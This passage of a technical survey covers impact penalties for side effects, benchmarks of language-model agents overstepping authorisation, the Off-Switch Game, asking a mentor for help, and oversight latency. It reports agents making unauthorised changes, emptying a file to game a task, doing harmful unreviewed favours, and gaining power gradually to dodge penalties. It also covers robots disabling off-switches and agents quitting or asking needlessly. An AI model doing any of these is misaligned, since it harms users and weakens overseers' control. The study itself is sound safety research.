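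| Weight on impact | Do nothing | Careful plan | Reckless plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 9.8 | 11 | Reckless |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | Careful |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | −48 | Nothing |

The agent chooses the careful plan for any weight between 0.25 and 5. A designer who doesn't know this range could start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggest this to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough, in the hope that the first useful plan to appear will also be the one with the least impact.

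That hope depends on the size of the reckless plan's reward. If the reward were 48 instead of 12, the careful plan would be best only for weights between 4.75 and 5. A designer who lowered the weight from 5 to 4 would go straight from an idle agent to a reckless one. Lindner and colleagues raise this objection to lowering the weight in fixed steps, citing an earlier warning by Armstrong and Levinstein that the useful range may be very small and hard to find safely. If the reckless plan's reward were 60, no weight would make the agent choose the careful plan, so smaller steps wouldn't help.

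Giving the same reward to every plan that completes the task would solve this part of the problem, because the plan with the least measured impact would then always appear first. This would be harder for tasks without a clear finish, such as running a factory as productively as possible. In either case, the measure has to assign the lowest impact to the careful plan.

### Splitting a large change into small steps

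An agent might try to escape the penalty by making a large change gradually. Whether this works depends on the formula. Suppose the agent's actions reduce the reward it could get for one auxiliary goal from 100 to 40, either all at once or in six equal steps. At each step, the agent is penalized for the difference from doing nothing.

| Penalty on each step | One step of 60 | Six steps of 10 |
|---|---|---|
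| Size of the change | 60 | 60 |
| Square of the change | 3,600 | 600 |
| Only the part of the change above 15 | 45 | 0 |

An agent can't evade a linear penalty summed over the steps this way in a world that stays still when the agent does nothing, because the changes have to add up to at least the distance between the start and the end. In the room, pushing the box from the middle to a wall has a penalty of 0.75 and pushing it on into a corner adds 0.19, for a total of 0.94, the same as in the table above. A threshold on each step fails because an agent that stays just below it can go any distance without a penalty.

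A penalty on the square of each step's change makes an agent slower. If the agent has to make a change of 60 units, the penalty's weight is 0.01, and each step also loses 1 point for time, then splitting the change equally over n steps loses 36/n + n points, which is lowest at six steps. The slowdown is useful only if someone checks the results between steps and can stop the agent, because otherwise the agent does the same damage over a longer time.

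The scaling in AUP could let an agent reduce its total penalty by gaining power gradually. AUP divides each penalty by how much the agent could currently achieve, and this number changes as the agent acts. With one auxiliary goal, a rise from 100 to 160 has a penalty of 0.60 in one step, but a total of only 0.49 in six equal steps. Splitting a fall from 100 to 40 in the same way increases the total from 0.60 to 0.85. Dividing by a fixed number, such as what the agent could achieve at the start, would remove this advantage of gaining power gradually.

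The agent has a different reason to delay under the other two baselines. It incurs the penalty again at every step while the deviation lasts, so it does better to make its changes late in the task.

### The SafeLife experiments

Relative reachability compares every pair of states. The room with the box has 57,600 pairs, but comparing every pair is impractical in a world with billions of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced *SafeLife*, a set of games with that many states, and called side effects a large and unsolved problem in reinforcement learning.

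SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Its reward does not depend on green cells, so any disturbance to them is a side effect. Small disturbances can spread chaotically.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with only one auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to earn that reward, then trained on the real task for most of the remaining steps while the penalty's weight gradually rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table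 compares the result with PPO training without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The penalty had no consistent effect on speed. On the third task, the penalised agent took about 780 steps per game, compared with 472 for the PPO agent. On the fourth, the penalised agent needed a third fewer steps than the PPO agent. When the researchers raised the final weight to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

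A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting grid reduced side effects more than AUP did on the second and third tasks, but the agent earned less reward. On the fourth task, where the grid changes by itself, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

These were good results for a method that was given no information about green cells. But the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew. The penalty also didn't protect anything while the agent was still learning.

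### Side effects of language-model agents

Research on language-model agents in 2026 has mostly measured side effects rather than penalised them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, then compared every change the models made with a list of changes the user had authorised. They made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

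Ambiguous requests account for much of this. For example, one task asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when there are two such emails. On these tasks, any change the agent made before asking for clarification counted as a violation, and the violation rate was 38.8%. On the other tasks it was 8.4%, or 4.1% among successful runs. The overall rate therefore depends on how many ambiguous tasks the benchmark includes. The rate also varied by model, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two achieved the goal about equally often.

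The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding tools on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also holds the only copy of some passwords. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, went beyond the request in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive tools did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the tool. On matched tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt specified exactly what it could touch, but did so 17.1% of the time otherwise.

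Some of the highest published rates come from tests that researchers designed to provoke side effects, so they don't show how common side effects are in ordinary use. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios for this purpose, found overstepping in 19.5% of its tasks. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one model kept rewording a coding task until another model both completed it and caused a particular harm. In one case, the user asked for a script that would merge two files without adding the same lines again if it ran twice. The agent prevented duplicates by emptying the second file. Newer models that had played no part in making the test completed 95% of the 150 best tasks, but only 37% of the 150 without causing the harm, so measuring task success alone reveals little about side effects.

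Counting changes is a poor way to measure these side effects, for the same reason that penalizing any difference from the starting grid worked badly in SafeLife. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) found that on a standard set of bug fixes, the typical agent changed 2.3 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of the extra edits were in tests, which a reviewer may welcome. Goel et al. undid each piece of code separately and reran the tests to see whether the fix needed it. By this standard, about 11% of the agents' code was unnecessary, compared with about 14% of the developers'. A stricter check reversed the comparison, so the safest conclusion is that agents and developers write similar shares of unnecessary code. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports much higher rates of unintended code changes, up to 59% for the worst combination of agent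 and task.

A few projects have tried to prevent side effects as well as count them. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied agents that edit shared files for one another when the usual reviewer is unavailable. In one set of tests, agents did such favours in 58.8% of runs. On tasks where a favour could do damage, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative existed every time. The researchers propose, among other remedies, a fixed rule that lets each agent directly change only the files its own task requires. This prevents all unreviewed favours, including harmless ones. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, which instead blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

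### Objections to measuring impact

Impact measures often ignore whether a change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each tonne of waste. If one process releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and another releases 2 tonnes of poison, the controller chooses the poison. Changing the penalty per tonne doesn't help, because at any level the controller either still chooses the poison or shuts the plant down.

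Turner and colleagues' approach partly answers this objection, because a designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, such as keeping a river clean, and the penalty then rises when the agent threatens those goals. Lindner and colleagues respond that writing good auxiliary goals for every situation is as hard as writing a good reward. Random goals avoid that work, but the evidence that they are good enough comes from grid worlds and simple games.

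Delayed effects are a second difficulty. Simulating the future helps, but the agent has to make an assumption about what it will do next. Turner and colleagues assume that it does nothing after the action it is evaluating. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent considering a jump would then have to assume that it won't try to land. They suggest simulating the agent's actual plan instead, which requires more computation and an accurate model of the world.

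Penalties can also block useful changes. If the plant's controller found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, an impact penalty would discourage the controller from using it. A designer who thought of this in advance could reward it, but the penalty is meant for changes nobody thought of. Penalising only losses would allow more improvements, but it would also let the agent disable its off-switch. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a reason to consult the designer, who could then approve the change.

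### Raising the weight when the goal is in doubt

Turner and colleagues write that the weight loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be. If so, an agent that is unsure what its user wants should give impact more weight. Suppose there is a probability p that the agent has misunderstood its task. If it has, its plan earns nothing and each unit of impact does 1 point of harm. If it hasn't, the plan earns its full reward and the impact is harmless. The expected value of a plan is

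(1 − p) × reward − p × impact.

Dividing by 1 − p doesn't change which plan is best, and gives

reward − [p / (1 − p)] × impact.

The right weight is therefore p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 when p is 10%, 1 when p is 50% and 9 when p is 90%. Given the careful and reckless plans in the earlier table, the agent should choose the reckless plan if p is below 20%, the careful plan if p is between 20% and 83%, and do nothing if p is above 83%. Greater goal uncertainty changes which option the agent chooses, but doesn't make it carry out either plan more slowly.

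Nobody seems to have published a test of a weight that rises with goal uncertainty. The closest work is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who use a penalty similar to AUP for language-model agents and adjust its weight after each action:

new weight = old weight + η × (loss − target loss rate).

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 1 and a target of 5%, each harmful action raises the weight by 0.95 and each safe one lowers it by 0.05. The weight stays level on average if one action in 20 is harmful. In the long run, the rule keeps the harm rate near or below the target, as long as a high enough weight makes the agent safe. But the weight rises only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first mistake deletes a database. A weight based on uncertainty about the goal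 could rise before any harm occurs.

The high rate of unauthorised changes on ambiguous requests is a reason to try this. But an agent may not recognise that a request is ambiguous, and GPT-5.1 usually didn't in Matsnev's shopping simulation. Even a large weight might not prevent mistakes about a goal that have little measurable impact, such as forwarding the wrong one of Alice's emails, which barely affects what anyone can do afterwards. A higher weight also doesn't reduce p, so an agent that stops because p is 90% will stay stopped until it learns more. A fair test would compare a rising weight with a rule that makes the agent ask its user at the same level of doubt.

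## Stopping to ask a person

When an agent stops because it doubts its goal, asking its principal is often the only way to learn what they want. Asking takes the person's time, and the answer may be wrong, so whether to ask depends on the person as well as on how much the agent doubts its goal.

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a person. The robot has a plan worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

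- Carry out the plan without letting the person object, which is worth U.
- Propose the plan and wait. The person either lets the robot proceed, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational person allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is then worth as much as learning U before acting, so with no cost of delay it is never worse than the alternatives. The gain over the robot's next best option is

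Δ = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]),

which is above zero whenever the plan might be good and might be bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan loses nothing by waiting, because the person steps in only when the robot is wrong.

This works because the person's decision depends on U. A shutdown caused by lightning would carry no information about the plan, so the robot would do better to protect itself against one. The game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and decide for itself.

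### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes approve bad plans and reject good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They model an error-prone person with

probability of approval = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The person almost never errs if β is close to 0, and effectively tosses a coin if β is very large. Mistakes are most common when U is near zero, where they matter least. The table applies the formula to the plan from earlier examples, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. That plan is worth 1 if the agent acts at once.

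| β | Chance that the person approves a plan worth −3 | Value of asking | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 27% | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.96 | −0.04 |

A fairly unreliable person is still worth asking when the agent is very unsure. But if the standard deviation drops to 1, asking the person with a β of 1 is worth only 0.87, so the agent should go ahead alone. It now has less to learn, and the person's mistakes outweigh the corrections.

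For any bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from asking is

Δ = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess).

The slope measures how strongly approval depends on the plan's value. The last term is what the agent would lose if the person overruled it just as often but at random.

Later work extends the result to other kinds of error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. The last row of the table shows that this uncertainty is not sufficient.

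Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot as unsure as possible makes it more willing to wait but less useful, because it can no longer tell which plans are worth proposing. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

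In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a perfectly rational person isn't always worth asking.

In one example, an agent has to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

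| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the risk of a crash outweighs the benefit of working code, and a person with version 2.0 should approve. The average payoff is then 1. The agent can raise the average to 1.75 by asking only about the version 2.0 code and running the version 1.0 code without asking, since the worst result of running the version 1.0 code is a harmless failure.

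The problem is that the agent's question leaves out what the agent knows. If the agent could tell the person which code it had, the person would choose correctly every time and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that an agent able to report everything it has observed can leave the decision to a rational person. A request such as "May I delete volume 7?" should therefore include what the agent has learned about volume 7.

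Garber and colleagues give cases in which the best agent defers less often when the person knows somewhat more, or when the two can exchange a limited message. The extra information never lowers the payoff, but the model assumes that the agent and the person share a goal. It therefore doesn't cover other reasons a designer may want the agent to defer, such as a suspicion that the agent's goals are wrong.

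The model also assumes that asking doesn't itself lower the payoff. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the Off-Switch Game depend on this assumption. If asking lowered the payoff by 0.2, it would no longer be worthwhile when β is 3 in the table for error-prone people.

### Mistakes that nobody can repair

The Off-Switch Game has one plan and one decision. An agent that works for months makes many decisions, and it would be of little use if it asked about all of them. It should learn from the answers and ask less over time. But if a single mistake can be irreparable, the agent can't find out by trial and error when it is safe to stop asking.

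*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each step, the agent either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what he or she would do in the same situation. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's overall chance of safety is the product of these probabilities for the actions taken.

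A proof shows that, without further assumptions, an agent whose rate of asking a mentor for help falls toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, given enough time. This is true even if the mentor would never cause one.

In a simplified version, an agent meets a million situations spread evenly along a line and must choose between two actions in each. The line has 10,000 sections, and a separate coin toss for each section has decided which action is safe there, so the agent can't use the answer in one section to infer the answer in another. The wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000.

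If the agent asks 1,000 times, it learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong in about half of them, for a total of about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. In this example, the agent could have protected itself by asking 10,000 times, once per section. The proof rules this out by making the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions.

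The same paper proves that both the agent's extra risk and its rate of asking can approach zero as the task gets longer, under these conditions:

- The agent can always reach a mentor who follows a consistent policy. The agent becomes nearly as safe as the mentor, so the mentor has to be very safe too.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. The coin tosses break this condition, because no pattern connects one section with the next.
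- For some of these families, the situations also have to be fairly spread out, so that an adversary can't keep picking exactly the ones the agent would get wrong.
- An action that the mentor considers right in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.
- The agent can measure how similar two situations are.

The agent gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor's answers so far, and uses them to propose an action. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that situation differs too much from the current one, the agent asks the mentor what to do. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random moments to keep learning which policies match the mentor's answers.

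An agent could avoid catastrophe by achieving nothing, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires it to earn reward. The paper describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart beforehand, so on its own it can only guess. With a mentor, and under similar conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls toward zero.

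These theorems show how fast asking declines, which Cohen and Hutter's proof about their pessimistic agent did not. The guaranteed decline can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a situation and the task lasts T steps, the 2025 limit on the rate of asking shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The task must be 16 times as long to halve that limit when n is 1, and about 4 million times as long when n is 10.

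Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and none exists. They suggest letting the agent learn from existing records first, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

### Choosing a question

Once an agent has decided to ask, it has to choose a question. One method is to pick the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the goal:

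expected information gain = H(goal now) − average of H(goal after each possible answer).

H is entropy, the measure of spread used for ensembles of models. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a restaurant table for Friday. The agent thinks the person may mean this Friday or next, and may want to sit inside or on the terrace. The four combinations are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits.

| Question | Expected information gain |
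|---|---|
| Which Friday? | 1 bit |
| Inside or on the terrace? | 1 bit |
| Do you mean this Friday, on the terrace? | 0.81 bits |
| Would you like me to book a table? | 0 bits |

The formula correctly rules out the last question, which sounds polite but wastes the person's time. It rates the top two equally, although a booking on the wrong day would ruin the evening and a table inside probably wouldn't. An agent that also considered the consequences of a mistake would ask about the date.

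A real agent can't list every goal and every possible answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead trained a small language model to ask good questions on behalf of a larger agent. Because they knew the simulated customer's true goal during training, they could reward the model by how much the question and answer raised the probability it gave to the text of that goal. If it asked nothing, the reward was zero. The simulated customer answered only specific, relevant questions, because a customer who revealed everything would have made any question look good.

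The researchers tested the model on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Source of questions | Tasks completed | Clarification turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Model trained to please a judge of question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Model trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Asking more questions didn't lead to more completed tasks. The model trained on information gain asked the fewest questions and was the only one that completed more tasks than an agent that asked none. The improvement is small, and the airline test had only 50 tasks, so a gain of 3 percentage points there is one or two tasks. In a wider comparison across five agents, Deng and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.7% with 0.3 extra steps per task.

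### Letting agents quit

A simpler approach is to let an agent stop when a task looks too risky. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios, such as making payments, managing smart locks and handling medical records. The instructions were harmless but left out something important.

Each model worked under three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. A "simple" prompt told the agent it could quit at any time. A "specified" prompt told it that it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely, but not while it still had a safe way to find out more.

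In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the baseline prompt, the agent sent the Bitcoin to the first address. With the simple prompt, it recognised the ambiguity but still sent the Bitcoin to the first address. With the specified prompt, it stopped and asked which address to use.

Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the baseline prompt with the specified prompt for some of the models.

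| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 → 1.15 | 1.07 → 1.13 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 → 0.42 | 0.77 → 0.86 | 8% |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.39 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Most of the open models rarely quit under any prompt, and their scores changed little.

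The safety result is convincing for these scenarios, but the helpfulness score measures whether quitting was reasonable and is a poor measure of how much work got done. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned almost three quarters of its tasks and scored nearly the same as before. That can happen because the scoring guide gives 2 points out of 3 to an agent that quits a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification, and 0 to one that does something dangerous.

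The scenarios were also all chosen to tempt the agent into a mistake. A fair test of the specified prompt would include ordinary tasks, where an agent that can't "rule out negative consequences" might quit unnecessarily. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Asking too little and asking too much

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that they need to ask. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks has three to five essential facts removed or made vague. In one task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races, but "quick" isn't defined. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions that address one of the gaps. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

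| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The models could do most of the work but often failed to ask for what they needed. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61%. On the programming tasks, no model resolved more than half. These results exaggerate the problem in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent could rarely solve without asking.

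Many gaps became visible only after the agent had begun work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had the task description without database access. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many of the important ones.

Trinh and colleagues also penalise needless questions. Their score combines the share of questions that were relevant (P) with the share of gaps that the agent resolved (R):

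score = 2PR / (P + R).

If an agent resolves 80% of the gaps but only 8% of its questions are relevant, its score is 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to raise this score improved its questions and its success rate. The improvement carried over between programming and database tasks, so the model had probably learned something general about when to ask.

A benchmark from October 2026 found the opposite fault. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, gave models problems such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting, with something left unsettled. The correct response follows from a simple rule:

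- If at least one action is acceptable under every possibility, take it.
- If each possibility has an acceptable action but no action suits them all, ask.
- If no action meets the requirements, propose the cheapest permitted change to them.

Suppose an agent is helping a group choose an apartment and doesn't know whether one member prefers a balcony or a second bathroom. If the same apartment is best either way, it has no reason to ask. If no apartment fits the budget, asking about balconies won't help, and the agent should suggest a higher budget.

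GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 93% of 4,320 problems. In half of the problems it had enough information to act, and the other half called for a question or a change. It made 303 of its 321 errors on the problems that called for action, an error rate of 14%, compared with less than 1% on the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, making 468 of its 551 errors on problems where it should have acted.

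The wording of the prompt explains part of this. On a separate set of paired problems, Li and colleagues compared their original instructions with a version that stated exactly what each response had to contain. GPT-6 Astra got both problems in a pair right 77% of the time with the original instructions and 98% of the time with the explicit ones. A designer may be able to prevent many needless questions by stating what a complete answer must contain.

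The two benchmarks' results are compatible. Li and colleagues put everything relevant in one prompt and offered asking as one of a few possible responses, which probably drew attention to what was missing. In Trinh and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to discover the gap in the middle of other work, when it could easily make a plausible assumption and carry on. Some of the contrast may also come from differences between the models of early and late 2026.

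### How often Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies agents in everyday use. It draws on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, the interface other companies use to build on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. A sample of 500,000 completed turns shows the most common reasons it stopped.

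| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops could give the agent information it didn't have. People interrupted for somewhat different reasons, most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

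Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random points would ask more often on them. The study doesn't measure whether the questions prevented mistakes.

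People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although they may also be giving the agent harder work.

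The approval figures come from an earlier version of the product, which required approval for each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a newer default on several plans. A classifier checks each tool call and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user.

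On the public API, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports asking selectively, since a rule that required approval only for irreversible calls would let more than 99% of calls run without it. But if each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Claude classified the calls from the context of single calls, and it could make the same kind of mistake as an agent that wrongly believes it can undo a deletion.

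### When to ask

An agent should first look for an action that is acceptable whatever the person meant, or for a safe check that would settle the matter. If it finds neither and would otherwise go ahead, it can compare the harm a question would prevent with what the question costs. It should ask if

p × q × L > (1 − p) × e × B + c.

Here p is the probability that the plan is wrong, and L is the loss that can't be undone if the agent carries out a wrong plan. The person catches a wrong plan with probability q and mistakenly rejects a good one with probability e. B is the benefit of a good plan, and c is the value lost by asking, including through delay. The formula describes a version of the Off-Switch Game in which U has two possible values, the person can make mistakes, and each question carries a penalty.

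All values in the table are in minutes of work. They are based on the assumptions that the person catches 90% of wrong plans and rejects 5% of good ones, and that each question takes 5 minutes.

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Benefit if right | Harm prevented by asking | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 30% | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.4 | Act |
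| Rewrite a program from a vague request | 30% | 120 | 120 | 32 | 9.2 | Ask |
| Delete a storage volume with no backup | 1% | 10,000 | 30 | 90 | 6.5 | Ask |
| Delete a volume with a tested backup | 1% | 30 | 30 | 0.3 | 6.5 | Act |

An agent that asked a person whenever its doubt exceeded 10% would ask about the variable but delete the volume without asking. With the backup, the agent is just as likely to be wrong about the volume, but the decision changes because someone can restore the data in half an hour.

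Someone who approves requests without reading them has a low q, and a long queue of requests raises c. If the agent would otherwise drop its plan, the comparison changes, and it should ask the person when the expected benefit of the good plans they would approve exceeds c plus the expected loss from the bad ones they would approve.

The agent's estimate of p is the least reliable number in the formula. If an overconfident agent put the chance of deleting the wrong volume at 0.01% instead of 1%, it would calculate that asking prevents 0.9 minutes of harm instead of 90, and would go ahead without asking. The fixed confirmation rule described earlier is therefore better for losses this large, and the calculation is better kept for smaller decisions.

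## How long the person takes, and how good the answer is

How quickly and how well a person answers an agent depends on how busy the person is, and therefore on how many other agents are asking. *Oversight latency* is the time between an agent's request or mistake and a person's effective response. It includes the time a message takes to arrive, the wait for someone to become free, and the time that person takes to read it and decide.

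### Moving, then waiting

In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of MIT studied people who operated a mechanical hand by remote control and saw its movements only after a delay, as they would if the hand were on the Moon. The operators moved the hand a little, waited to see the result, then moved it again. Ferrell found that this *move-and-wait* strategy made the length of a task easy to predict:

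time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay.

A one-minute task with 8 waits takes 84 seconds if each wait lasts 3 seconds, and 81 minutes if each lasts 10 minutes. In the second case, halving the number of waits would save 40 minutes, while moving the hand faster would save less than a minute. The pattern held in later experiments with more flexible arms, where delay slowed the most precise parts of a task the most.

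An operator who keeps making corrections without waiting acts on old information. Suppose an agent continuously corrects an error at a rate K, based on what the error was T minutes ago:

change in the error per minute = −K × (the error T minutes ago).

The error shrinks to zero only if K × T is below π/2 (about 1.57). At π/2, the error swings back and forth forever, and each full swing takes four times as long as the delay. The agent's corrections lag the error by a quarter of a swing, so they are strongest just as the error passes through zero, and they carry it equally far to the other side.

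With a ten-minute delay, the agent must correct less than about 16% of the gap per minute. To avoid overshooting at all, it must keep K × T below about 0.37, which means correcting less than 3.7% per minute. With an hour's delay, the limits fall to 2.6% and 0.6% per minute.

These limits apply when an agent makes continuing adjustments, such as changing an advertising budget in response to a manager's comments on old figures, but not when a person gives a single yes-or-no approval. An agent that moves and waits also avoids them, because it starts each move from an up-to-date result. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) use a related "act-and-wait" method to stabilise a vehicle that a person drives remotely.

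### When many agents ask one person

Most of the delay in getting an answer often comes from other requests. Suppose one reviewer takes two minutes per request on average, and so can clear 30 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly in the standard way, the average time from request to answer is

1 / (30 − requests per hour) hours.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to an answer | Requests still open after 15 minutes |
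|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | Under 1% |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes | 29% |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 78% |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

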